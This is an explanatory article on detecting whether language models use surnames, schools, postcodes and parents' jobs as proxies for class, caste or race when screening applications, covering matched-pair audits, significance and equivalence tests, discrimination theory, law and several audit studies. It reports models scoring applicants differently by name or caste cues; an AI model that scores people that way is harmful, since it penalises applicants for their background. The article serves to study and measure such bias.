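# Detecting when language models use names, schools, neighbourhoods and relatives as evidence about a person

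## What it means to use family background as evidence

Employers, lenders and universities use large language models to read applications and score or sort them. A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. Most applications contain details that let a reader guess the applicant's family background, meaning the family's class or caste, its wealth, and the parents' education and occupations. Researchers test whether a model detects these details and whether they change its decisions. The invented record below contains four such details, along with some exam results.

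| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surname | Tranter |
| Secondary school | Millbrook Community School |
| Postcode | QX4 7LD |
| Father's occupation | Warehouse operative |
| Grades | A-levels: Mathematics A, Economics B, English B |

The applicant wants a trainee post at an accountancy firm. A-levels are the exams that English pupils sit at about eighteen. Each of the first four lines is a cue, a detail that lets a reader guess at the applicant's background. A cue becomes a proxy when it stands in for a characteristic that the record leaves out.

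### What each cue carries

Parents hand down surnames along with property and position, so some surnames stay more common among the well-off for generations, and in India a surname can indicate caste. Surnames also carry information about ethnicity, religion and region, and people change them when they marry. First names carry information about family background too. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to calculate the share of mothers who had finished high school, by the child's first name. Among White girls, the share was 96.6% for those named Emily and 80.7% for those named Carrie. Among Black boys, it was 73.9% for those named Jamal and 53.3% for those named Leroy.

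Schools admit pupils by fee, entrance exam or distance from home, and each of these links a school's name to the parents' wealth. But an employer can also learn from the name which subjects the school teaches and how well. A firm that had already trained twenty former Millbrook pupils would have an ordinary reason to consider whether an applicant went there.

House prices and rents sort families by income, so a postcode is evidence of how much money a family has. It also determines the length of the commute and affects the value of the house that secures a mortgage lender's loan.

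The father's occupation is hardly a proxy for family background, since parents' occupations are part of what the term means, and it is evidence of little else. A bookkeeper's child may have seen ledgers at home or know people in the trade, and a father who works for one of the firm's clients could create a conflict of interest. Neither point matters much for a warehouse operative's child applying to an accountancy firm.

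This overlap makes test results harder to interpret. If a researcher replaces Millbrook with an expensive boarding school, the information about both teaching and parents' money changes, so either could explain a change in the score. Changing the father's job instead gives a clearer result because the school stays the same. Deleting all four cues still leaves information about family background in the record, because the grades remain and children from better-off families get better grades on average.

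### Five claims that need five tests

Someone who says that a model "uses class" may mean any of the following.

1. *The model can state the link.* Asked what sort of family sends its children to Millbrook, it gives an answer. Such a link is an association, and a researcher can test for it by asking.
2. *The model represents the link internally while it reads the record.* This is a claim about its activations. Activations are the numbers that the model's network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. They differ from one text to the next, and the model's output depends on them. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a characteristic from those numbers.
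3. *The link changes the decision.* The test needs a matched pair: two versions of one record that are identical except for a single cue. The change in the model's score or choice is the decision effect, and there are several ways to calculate it across many pairs.
4. *The link changes the decision more than the evidence supports.* Here the researcher compares the model's reliance on the cue, meaning the average decision effect, with an evidence reference: the reliance that a stated statistical standard would show on the same data. That takes data in which someone knows the right weight of the cue, and real hiring records rarely provide it.
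5. *The model's stated reasons cite the cue.* A researcher reads the reasoning that the model writes and checks it against the measured decision effect. If a cue changes decisions and the reasoning does not cite it, the result is an unverbalised bias.

Reliance beyond the evidence implies a decision effect, but otherwise none of these claims implies another. A model may have learned from its training text that boarding schools cost money, and answer correctly when asked, yet give that fact no weight when it scores an accountancy trainee. A probe may find family background in the activations of a model whose scores do not change with it. A model can also cite the school in its reasons when the school made no difference to the score, so even an explanation that looks frank needs to be checked with a matched pair.

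Training can also make one of the claims true of a model and another false. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Developers use it to teach a general model a task or a habit, such as declining to guess at a person's class. A model with that habit would do well on the test for association, but the scores it gives might still drop whenever the father works in a warehouse.

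### Statistical discrimination

Bertrand and Mullainathan explain that economists divide theories of discrimination into two types. In taste-based theories, an employer, a co-worker or a customer dislikes a group. In theories of statistical discrimination, the decision-maker cannot see how good an applicant will be, so they use the average of the applicant's group to improve their guess, and they may do this without disliking anyone.

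The difference comes down to two probabilities. Suppose the firm cares about one outcome, whether a trainee passes the professional exams within three years. A firm that looks only at merits, here the grades, estimates

P(outcome given merits).

A firm that also looks at the father's occupation estimates

P(outcome given merits and cue).

In an invented example, 70% of past trainees with the same grades as Tranter passed. The pass rate was 76% among the 40% whose fathers had professional jobs and 66% among the other 60%. The first estimate for Tranter is therefore 0.70 and the second is 0.66. If the firm has one place left and ranks by the second estimate, Tranter loses it to someone with the same grades whose father is a solicitor.

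The lower figure is justified only if the cue predicts the outcome *among people with the same merits*. A higher overall pass rate among children of professionals isn't enough, because the grades may already contain all the information that the father's job could add. In that case the two probabilities are equal, and any decision effect goes beyond the evidence.

How much a cue can legitimately add also depends on how good the other information is. In the standard version of the theory, which the economist Edmund Phelps published in 1972, the decision-maker treats a test score as a noisy measure of ability and pulls it towards the group's average:

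estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group average,

where r, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the score. Say Tranter scores 70 and the two groups average 60 and 50. With r at 0.5 the estimates are 65 and 60. With r at 0.8 they are 68 and 66, and with a perfectly reliable score the group drops out altogether. So a cue that deserves some weight in a thin record deserves less in a full one, and a model that gave it the same weight in both would be making a mistake even by the lights of someone who approves of statistical discrimination.

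The formula assumes that a score means the same thing in both groups, which may not be true. If Millbrook has few specialist mathematics teachers, an A there may take more ability than an A at a school with small classes and private tutors, and the correct adjustment is then upward. The same cue can therefore lower an estimate because the group average is lower and raise it because the grade reflects more ability. General knowledge about social class is not enough to determine which effect is larger, so we need data on the particular outcome.

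### Is it sound inference, or a failure to judge the individual?

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defends the use of predictive cues. He argues that all judgement about people relies on generalisations. An A in mathematics counts in Tranter's favour only because people with an A have usually turned out to be good with figures, though some have not. An objection to a cue therefore has to show that the generalisation is false, weaker than other available evidence, or objectionable on some further ground. Ignoring a valid cue also produces more wrong decisions, which harm the firm or an applicant who would have passed but did not get the place. Schauer accepts that there can be good reasons to set aside a true generalisation, and race is the leading example, but those reasons need to be stated, and calling the generalisation a stereotype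 is not enough.

The opposing view holds that people have a claim to be judged as individuals. If that means using no group information at all, the view fails for the reason Schauer gives, since the firm would have to ignore the grades too. Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) offers a more careful version, in which treating someone as an individual means giving proper weight to the evidence of how they have shaped their own life and respecting their capacity to make their own choices. The grades partly reflect years of the applicant's own work, while the father's job reflects nothing the applicant did. A firm therefore fails Eidelson's test if it lets the father's job keep it from giving proper weight to the applicant's A in mathematics.

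Eidelson's test is weaker than many critics of profiling would like. A firm that gives the grades full weight and then deducts four percentage points for the father's job may well pass it. Ruling that out takes a further argument, for example that the deduction penalises people again for a disadvantage that already held them back in the classroom. California's employment rules adopt a stricter principle than Eidelson's for the characteristics they protect. Section 11006 of the California Code of Regulations calls for evaluation by individual skills, knowledge and abilities, "not on the basis of characteristics generally attributed to a group".

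Which test matters depends on which side of this dispute one takes. Someone who accepts Schauer's argument sees no fault in a decision effect itself, and would test whether the model relies on family background more than the evidence supports. If a father's job should never count, any decision effect is a fault, and an evidence reference only shows how well the model discriminates. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, which underlies a surprising number of disputes about "bias" in models.

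### Where decision-makers consider background on purpose

Some institutions deliberately take background into account. Many British universities make contextual offers, under which they may admit an applicant from a school with poor results, or from a neighbourhood that sends few people to university, with lower grades than the standard offer requires. One reason is to predict ability better, because grades from such a school understate what the applicant can do. Another is to correct for disadvantage, and this reason would apply even if considering background did not improve the prediction.

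India writes the corrective reason into its constitution. The constitution's *Fundamental Rights* allow the state to make special provision for "socially and educationally backward classes", Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, including in admission to private colleges. The state may reserve public posts for backward classes that are not adequately represented in state services. The amended text in UN Women's *Constitution of India 1949, as amended to 2023* also permits special provision for economically weaker groups outside those categories.

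A model that ignored the school line would do its job badly in a contextual admissions office. So whether a decision effect is an error depends partly on the model's instructions, and testers have to specify those before they can count errors.

### The law in December 2026

Legal protection for family background is uneven. The EU Charter bans discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and birth, but the official explanations in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* limit the ban to the Union's own institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the same three grounds but applies only alongside another Convention right. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) discusses nationality cases under "national or social origin"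 and mostly cases about children born outside marriage under "birth", so it offers little guidance on penalties for a father's job. The Constitution of India is more explicit, forbidding the state to discriminate solely because of caste and adding descent and residence for public employment. US federal employment law has no general protection for class. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, national origin, sex and religion, according to *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination* from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the act. The further grounds listed in the agency's sixtieth-anniversary report (EEOC, 2025), such as age, disability and genetic information, do not include class either. California protects ancestry but not class. Its rules on automated decisions in employment, due to take effect on 1 October 2025 according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil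 Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), forbid employers to use a proxy that discriminates on a protected basis. The council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". Under that definition, a postcode is a proxy if it correlates closely with race or ancestry, but not merely because it correlates with wealth. The same text makes the quality, recency and results of an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence, so the choice of test can matter in court.

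### The correspondence experiment

Most tests for decision effects in language models are based on a method that economists and sociologists developed to study human employers. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send out written applications from invented people, vary one detail at random, and count the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on race is the best-known example.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They chose the names from birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race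 each name suggested. They dropped names that didn't reliably suggest the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome.

Résumés with White names drew calls or e-mails about an interview 9.65% of the time, and résumés with Black names 6.45%. The names were assigned at random, so they caused the gap. An extra year of work experience raised the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a White name helped roughly as much as eight more years of experience. At 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a reply. White applicants did better at 111 advertisements and Black applicants at 46, so the average gap is the net result of differences in both directions.

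Better credentials did not close the gap. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, and chance could easily explain that smaller increase. If employers were using race to guess at skills they could not see, we might expect proof of skill to help Black applicants more than White applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that neither taste-based nor statistical theories of discrimination explained all the results well.

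They also assigned home addresses at random, and an address in a wealthier, better-educated or Whiter neighbourhood brought more replies. The address itself therefore made a difference, although an adult's address reflects their own means at least as much as their parents'.

They also asked whether employers might have been reacting to class rather than race, since a name like Latoya could suggest a poor family. If so, names more common among children of better-educated mothers should have drawn more replies within each race. Instead, these names tended to draw fewer replies in all four groups, divided by race and sex, though none of the correlations was statistically significant. They took this as evidence against the class explanation, but it is fairly weak evidence. Each group had only eight or nine usable names, with around 200 résumés per female name and 70 per male name, and employers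 may not know which names go with educated mothers. The check makes it less likely that class explains the racial gap, but it doesn't show how employers would treat a cue that signalled only class.

The study's method applies to language models more readily than its numerical results do, and it is easier to use on them. The researchers could not sensibly send a Boston employer the same résumé twice under two names, so they had to compare averages across different résumés. A tester can give a model the Tranter record in one session and an otherwise identical Fairfax-Lyle record in another, with nothing carried over between sessions.

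## Matched records that differ only in a name

A name is the easiest cue to change because it appears only once or twice in an application, and a tester can replace it without changing the grades, jobs or dates. Most audits of language models therefore start with names. Testers still need to take care, because a name carries several signals at once and a model does not always give the same answer to the same application.

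### Choosing the names

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model favours Fairfax-Lyle over Tranter because Fairfax-Lyle sounds upper-class. The tester needs several surnames that sound upper-class and several that don't, since any single surname may have a famous bearer or an odd spelling. The tester also needs some evidence that the two sets differ in the class they suggest and in little else.

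That evidence is plentiful for race but thin for class. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, uses 36 first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan and summarises in an appendix what researchers know about them. Surveys have measured which race people perceive in each name. The study of perceived class cited in the appendix published its results as a chart, without a table of scores, so a tester cannot look up how upper-class a name such as Emily sounds. Better evidence on class exists for Chilean surnames. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) takes surnames from groups with validated scores for socioeconomic status, between 40 and 56 for its low-status groups and around 80 for its high-status ones.

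A model may infer different things from a name than people do, so careful testers also ask the model what it infers. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in 801 real applications for teaching posts in Texas, then had each model report the race and gender of the invented applicant. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. A tester interested in class would ask what sort of family the applicant comes from. If the model doesn't associate the surnames Fairfax-Lyle and Tranter with different classes, finding no effect on its decisions doesn't show how it would treat a class cue it did recognise.

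Elite surnames are also usually rare, so a model that reacted only to unfamiliar strings of letters could look as though it were reacting to class. In *Algorithmic Inheritance*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate how common American surnames were on a scale from 0 to 10. It rated the names of old dynasties 3.6 points lower than ordinary ones. The usual remedy is to add a third set of surnames that are equally rare but carry no particular status. If the model treats the elite names differently from both the rare names and the common ones, unfamiliarity alone can't be the reason.

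### Running the pairs

Once the names are ready, the tester makes matched pairs from a set of base records. An e-mail address or reference letter that still contains the old surname can spoil a pair, as can a first name of the other sex, which adds a second cue. The tester gives the model each copy in a fresh session with the same instructions.

One more copy has no name. Without it, the tester could not tell whether a gap between the Fairfax-Lyle and Tranter copies means that the model rewards the first name or penalises the second, and would not notice if the model marked down every record with a name.

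The tester should also send identical copies of each record, because the software that runs a model can vary its output even at a temperature of zero. Temperature is a setting on most models that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and many testers set it to zero and treat the answers as fixed. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, ran every prompt twice because of this variation, even though they had the models always pick the most likely next word. The disagreement between two runs of the same record under the same name gives a noise floor, and a change of name counts as an effect only if it produces more disagreement than that.

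If the model gives scores, the tester measures the model's reliance on the name by averaging the score differences within pairs. Comparing within pairs removes the differences between strong and weak applicants, which are normally far larger than the effect of a surname.

### A worked example

Yes-or-no decisions need a little more arithmetic. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs, each with an elite surname on one copy and a common surname on the other, and gets these hypothetical results.

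| | Common surname: advance | Common surname: reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Elite surname: advance** | 410 | 38 |
| **Elite surname: reject** | 22 | 530 |

In 940 pairs, both copies received the same decision. In the other 60, called discordant pairs, only one copy advanced. It was the copy with the elite surname in 38 pairs and the copy with the common surname in 22. Overall, the elite copies advanced 44.8% of the time and the common copies 43.2%, a gap of (38 − 22)/1,000, or 1.6 percentage points.

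Could chance explain it? If the surname made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Sixty tosses should give about 30 heads, and 38 is somewhat more than we'd expect. McNemar's test puts a number on this. With b and c standing for the two discordant counts, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 16² / 60 = 256/60 = 4.27,

which gives a p-value of about 0.04. A split at least this uneven would turn up about 4% of the time if the surname had no effect, and by the usual 5% convention the result is statistically significant. It is only just significant. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a correction for the fact that counts move in whole steps. This gives 225/60 = 3.75 and a p-value of about 0.053, on the other side of the line. Nothing about the model has changed between the two calculations, which is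 a good reason to look at the size of the gap and its uncertainty instead of the p-value alone.

The standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where n is the number of pairs. Here it is 0.77 points, so the 90% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 2.9 points.

We can also use that interval to test whether the effect is small enough to ignore. In an equivalence test, the tester fixes a margin in advance, say 2 points in either direction, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a true gap above +2 and one to rule out a true gap below −2. The model passes both at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Our interval reaches 2.9, so the model fails. The tester has some evidence that the surname matters and cannot rule out an effect larger than 2 points.

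A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect, though people often read it that way. Suppose another tester runs only 200 pairs and finds 12 discordant ones, split 7 to 5. The gap is 1 point and the p-value is about 0.56. But the 90% interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the true effect could be more than twice the size of the "significant" one above. The test was too small to have much chance of detecting an effect. With 20,000 pairs and the original proportions, the interval would shrink to between 1.3 and 1.9 points, and the effect would be clearly real but still inside the margin.

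These formulas assume that the pairs are independent and that discordant pairs reflect the surname. Both assumptions often fail. If a tester makes the 1,000 pairs from 100 base records, the ten pairs from each record will tend to behave alike, and the interval should be wider. A common fix is to resample whole records at random many times and see how much the gap varies. Random variation also produces discordant pairs, in roughly equal numbers each way. It adds nothing to the gap on average, but it hides how many applicants the surname affected. The 60 discordant pairs could consist of 44 produced by chance, split evenly, and 16 in which the elite surname helped the applicant. Or the surname may have helped 38 applicants and hurt 22. Only repeat runs can distinguish the two cases.

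### The Chilean surname study

The most complete published test of surnames as a class cue comes from Chile. Researchers there had already mapped surnames in the records of more than four million Santiago residents and found that high-status names cluster in a few elite neighbourhoods. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested 30 surnames in August 2026, split equally among elite, common and rare names. The rare names had no status label and served only as a control for unfamiliarity. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts, giving 8,256 responses.

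Part of the study measured how strongly models associate surnames with status. In the forced version, the model had to divide 100 probability points among ranked outcomes, once for the prestige of the person's university and once for the type of secondary school. The score was the average number of points given to the high-status outcomes. Elite surnames scored higher than common ones in seven of the eight models. The exception was GPT-5.4 Nano, whose 6-point difference could have been chance. Elite surnames also scored higher than rare ones in all eight models, so unfamiliarity does not explain the result.

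A second version let the models abstain by answering that a surname was not enough to infer anyone's background. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max abstained every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained on every common and rare surname but gave an answer for every elite one.

The models made these decisions about 192 invented profiles for academic selection, professional hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of legitimate evidence, and a fixed formula gave the score the evidence deserved. The models scored every profile under three conditions: with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name.

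| Model | Forced association, elite minus common | Gave an answer when free to abstain (elite / common) | Decision effect, elite minus common | Same effect in standard deviations | Within ±0.10 SD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 100% / 0% | −0.010 | −0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | 100% / 45% | +0.052 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | 75% / 55% | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
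| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | 0% / 0% | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | 0% / 0% | +0.536 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | 0% / 0% | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | 5% / 0% | +0.146 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | 0% / 0% | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

In the association test, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62.10 more points on high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, but its scores for otherwise identical profiles differed by only a hundredth of a point. An auditor who ran only the association test would have ranked Gemini the worst of the eight models. The abstention results were also a poor guide to how models scored matched profiles. Claude Sonnet 5 readily guessed at status and Qwen 3.7 Max never did, yet both met the equivalence margin.

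Abdullah X had fixed that margin in advance at 0.10 standard deviations, a tenth of the typical spread in a model's scores. Five models met it and three did not. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise. GPT-5.4 Nano's 95% interval ran from −6.9 to +4.4 points, so the model could have given elite surnames a sizeable penalty or a sizeable bonus. Llama 4 Maverick showed a small advantage for elite surnames (p = 0.04), so close to the margin that the test could not rule out an advantage beyond it.

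One drawback of setting the margin in standard deviations is that it allows a different number of points for each model. Calculated from the published figures, 0.10 standard deviations is about 1.7 points for Qwen 3.7 Max but only 0.15 for Llama 4 Maverick, whose scores barely varied. "Equivalent" is therefore a stricter standard for Llama than for Qwen. A firm that shortlists everyone above a cut-off might well care about 1.7 points, and with either model a candidate near the cut-off could still gain or lose a place.

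The study's title refers to another result, a correlation of 0.201 (p = 0.63) across the eight models between the strength of the association and the size of the decision effect. I put little weight on this correlation.

With only eight models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible, by the standard formula, with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the decision effects were also close to zero, and much of the variation among them was probably noise, so there was little to correlate with. A finer analysis by surname pair within each model gave a correlation of 0.065 from 80 points, but those points are not independent. The results for individual models are stronger evidence, because five of the eight had decision effects inside the margin and four of those five had association scores of 36 points or more.

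Qwen 3.7 Max gave profiles lower scores with a name than without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common surnames and 5.8 for rare surnames. These were the study's only secondary differences to survive a correction for the number of comparisons. Comparing only elite and common surnames would not have shown that adding a name lowered scores. Elite surnames also had no reliable advantage when the names were moved into the file's metadata or when the explicit weights for each kind of evidence were removed.

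Abdullah X had also planned to repeat runs, switch to English, and compare DeepSeek's model across hosting providers. But spending had reached $7.10 by the end of the main study, above the planned limit of $6.75, and none of these checks took place. The study therefore has no measure of how much results vary between identical runs, and its results hold for one set of prompts in one language.

Each profile also gave the models the relevant evidence, and the main test included instructions on how to weigh it. Under the theory of statistical discrimination, a group cue should matter least in these conditions.

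### When the surname is nearly all the evidence

Pataranutaporn and colleagues gathered 300 American and 300 Thai surnames, some from Forbes lists of the richest people, some from old or royally honoured families, some common, and some that merely sounded like the others. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each surname from 0 to 10 on ten questions. The prompts described the person's qualifications as good, middling or poor, or gave no information about them. The researchers ran each combination three times, which produced 72,000 ratings.

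Given only the surname, the model rated people with old American dynastic names 2.2 points wealthier and 0.4 points more intelligent than people with common names. The effects on recommendations were smaller and did not all favour the elite. Old Thai family names raised recommendation scores for executive jobs by 0.14 points. For entry-level jobs in the United States, dynastic surnames lowered scores by 0.57 points and the surnames of the very rich lowered them by 0.51. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the model treats wealthy people as unlikely to want such jobs. If so, a test that used only entry-level jobs would find a bias against the upper class, though a test that used only executive jobs might find the opposite.

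The sound-alike surnames raised the model's ratings of intelligence in Thailand, much as the real elite names did. But an elite sound alone seldom improved its recommendations, and in the United States it more often lowered them.

Adding qualifications removed most of the surname effects, as statistical discrimination predicts. The remaining effects were concentrated among candidates with weak credentials. The theory doesn't predict this, because a clear record of poor results is still clear evidence about the candidate. The pattern looks more like giving well-born candidates the benefit of the doubt.

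Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, also gave GPT-4o-mini only names, drawn from 45,000 combinations of first and last names. For boys, the predicted school mathematics score averaged 87.8 with a Chinese name, 84.7 with a White American name and 79.2 with a Thai name. As in the forced association test in Chile, the model had to answer without any other evidence. The test measures what the model links to a name, and these differences might not appear if a school supplied the pupil's actual marks.

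### Surnames as signals of ethnicity and caste

Language models can infer a great deal from names. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared several models with the standard American method, which combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the area where a person lives. The test used 10,000 Florida voters who had stated their race when they registered, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Given a full name and a county, Gemini 3 Flash identified voters' stated race correctly 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard method. The model's highest accuracy with the same inputs, 84.7%, comes from a sample of 300 voters on which the standard method reached 79.8%.

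Much of Gemini's lead came from first names, which the standard method ignores. Gemini scored 76.0% with only a surname and a county, and 69.7% with only a surname. The equal group sizes also lower the standard method's score, because it does well on White voters and badly on minorities.

Caste is harder to infer from names, and the difficulty depends on the region. Dasanaike asked Gemini to sort Indian names into four official categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The model reached 74.0% on land records from Bihar and 57.0% on elected village heads in Rajasthan. In Bihar it identified 97.3% of people from Scheduled Castes, because surnames such as Paswan are well-known markers there. In Rajasthan it identified 48.0%. The model reached 99.2% when sorting 130 members of parliament into Scheduled Castes and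 Scheduled Tribes, but it may have recognised some of them because they are public figures.

This variation matters for caste audits. Some state a person's caste outright, so the model has nothing to infer, while the others give a surname and leave the model to infer caste from it.

Studies that state caste explicitly find large effects. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima Alunty*, took 200 real profiles from an Indian matrimonial website, removed the names, and varied the stated caste and income. Five models rated each match from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between castes grew, with an additional penalty for candidates from Dalit communities, at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy. But the prompt told the model to answer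 as a 25-year-old of a given caste who "comes from a traditional family", and a model that correctly predicted such a family's prejudices would produce these ratings. The results show that the models can reproduce the hierarchy in detail and will apply it when the prompt calls for it, but not how the same models would treat a job application.

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for economic advice, such as what salary a software engineer should expect, and changed one stated characteristic at a time. Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average. That figure covers 87 labels, of which only 24 concern caste and the rest concern religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. It also averages the size of the differences regardless of direction, so both bias and random variation raise it. Nair and colleagues separately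 checked whether the same groups consistently ranked highest, using a measure that runs from 0 for no consistency to 1 for a fixed ranking. The rankings were more consistent than chance would produce but far from stable, and the highest average for any model was 0.34.

Studies that indicate caste only by surname report mixed results. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) added surnames to 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job in India. Some surnames came from the government's list for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and others served as controls. Across four models, they found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and either scores or shortlisting. They also cite two earlier Indian studies. One found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while the other changed names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

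Roy and colleagues also picked out individual examples afterwards from the thousands of comparisons in the same audit, and a large enough search will turn up big gaps in both directions even if they come from noise. For one surgeon's résumé with some qualifications removed, DeepSeek's model gave a score of 30 to "Rahul Damor", whose surname is on the Scheduled list, and 70 to "Rahul Tiwari". For a legal résumé, another model gave 78 to "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the researchers had classed as disadvantaged, and 55 to "Sneha Jha". That classification is questionable, since Yadav is usually a surname of the Other Backward Classes, not the Scheduled Castes.

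The studies also differ in other ways, including the task, the models and the measure of bias, so comparing them cannot show whether models penalise caste when it is stated but ignore it when a surname implies it. An average effect near zero for surnames could also mean that the model did not infer caste from many of them, which the Rajasthan figures make quite plausible. To separate these explanations, researchers still need to test copies of the same résumés, some with a surname and others with an explicit statement of caste, and ask the model separately what caste it infers from each surname.

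### Large hiring audits by race

Race has received far more attention. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 pairs of applications and matched them to 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Fourteen models each answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

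The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It advanced 91% of all applicants, so it rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The gaps in favour of Black names ranged from 0.37 points to 3.01 points, the largest being for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points.

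With this many pairs, even tiny gaps are statistically significant. For nine of the fourteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the race gap lies entirely within one percentage point of zero, yet five of those nine gaps are statistically significant. If Gao and colleagues had set an equivalence margin of one percentage point in advance, those five models would have counted both as biased and as treating the two groups practically equivalently. Whether a gap of 0.6 percentage points matters depends on how many people the model screens. Among a million applicants split equally between the two groups, it would mean a difference of about 3,000 interviews.

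Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial learning from text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and their older generation consists of a single model. Gaebler and colleagues had already found moderately higher ratings for minority and female names in several models of the GPT-4 generation, using real applications for teaching jobs, so the direction of the effect does not depend on one set of invented résumés.

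An average gap near zero can also hide many differences between individual pairs. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, showed a gap of 0.16 points, yet it gave different answers to the two copies in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of them. The answers favoured the White name in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black name in 1,421. The researchers set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed, so the counts don't separate differences caused by the names from those that would have happened anyway.

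Nghiem and colleagues measured this in a different task. Four models wrote 982,656 short summaries of invented résumés carrying names that signalled eight combinations of race and gender. Three sentences of each summary reported facts, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant fitted the job. The names had almost no average effect. Mean length differed by less than one word between groups, and emotional tone hardly changed. Differences appeared in a minority of cases, mostly in the assessment of fit. For one chief executive's post, summaries of the same résumé presented the applicant as far more of a leader under a Black man's name than under an Asian woman's.

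Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10, as a recruiter might. When they read the full résumé, scores differed slightly but systematically by race and gender. When they read only the fourth sentence, no group had a meaningful overall advantage, but the scores became less stable. The share of applicants whose score moved by two points or more across the eight names rose from 8.1% to 20.6% for one model and from 5.4% to 14.0% for the other.

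The repeat runs help explain this. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name shifted the wording unusually far, the wording also shifted unusually far when the researchers ran the same name twice. The name mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. A cheap precaution for employers would be to run each application twice and send the unstable ones to a person. An applicant could still lose a place because of this instability, even though the model did not consistently disadvantage anyone.

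None of these figures can be used to estimate class bias. The researchers chose the names to signal race and gender, and did not measure how much, if at all, the names also suggest a rich or poor family. A model could also favour Black names while marking down names that sound poor. If developers did train models to avoid penalising Black applicants, their legal and public reasons for doing so apply much less to a warehouse worker's child. Testing for class bias would require names that vary in class within each racial group. Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures on mothers' education are a starting point, since they differ between Emily and Carrie and between Jamal and Leroy, but a tester would first have to check that the model associates these names with different classes.

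## Schools, neighbourhoods and relatives as cues

When a tester changes an applicant's surname from Tranter to Fairfax-Lyle, the applicant's qualifications stay the same. Replacing Millbrook Community School with a boarding school changes the evidence about the teaching the applicant received as well as their family's money. The boarding school may also be in a richer region and send more of its pupils into accountancy. An employer could defend giving weight to some of these differences.

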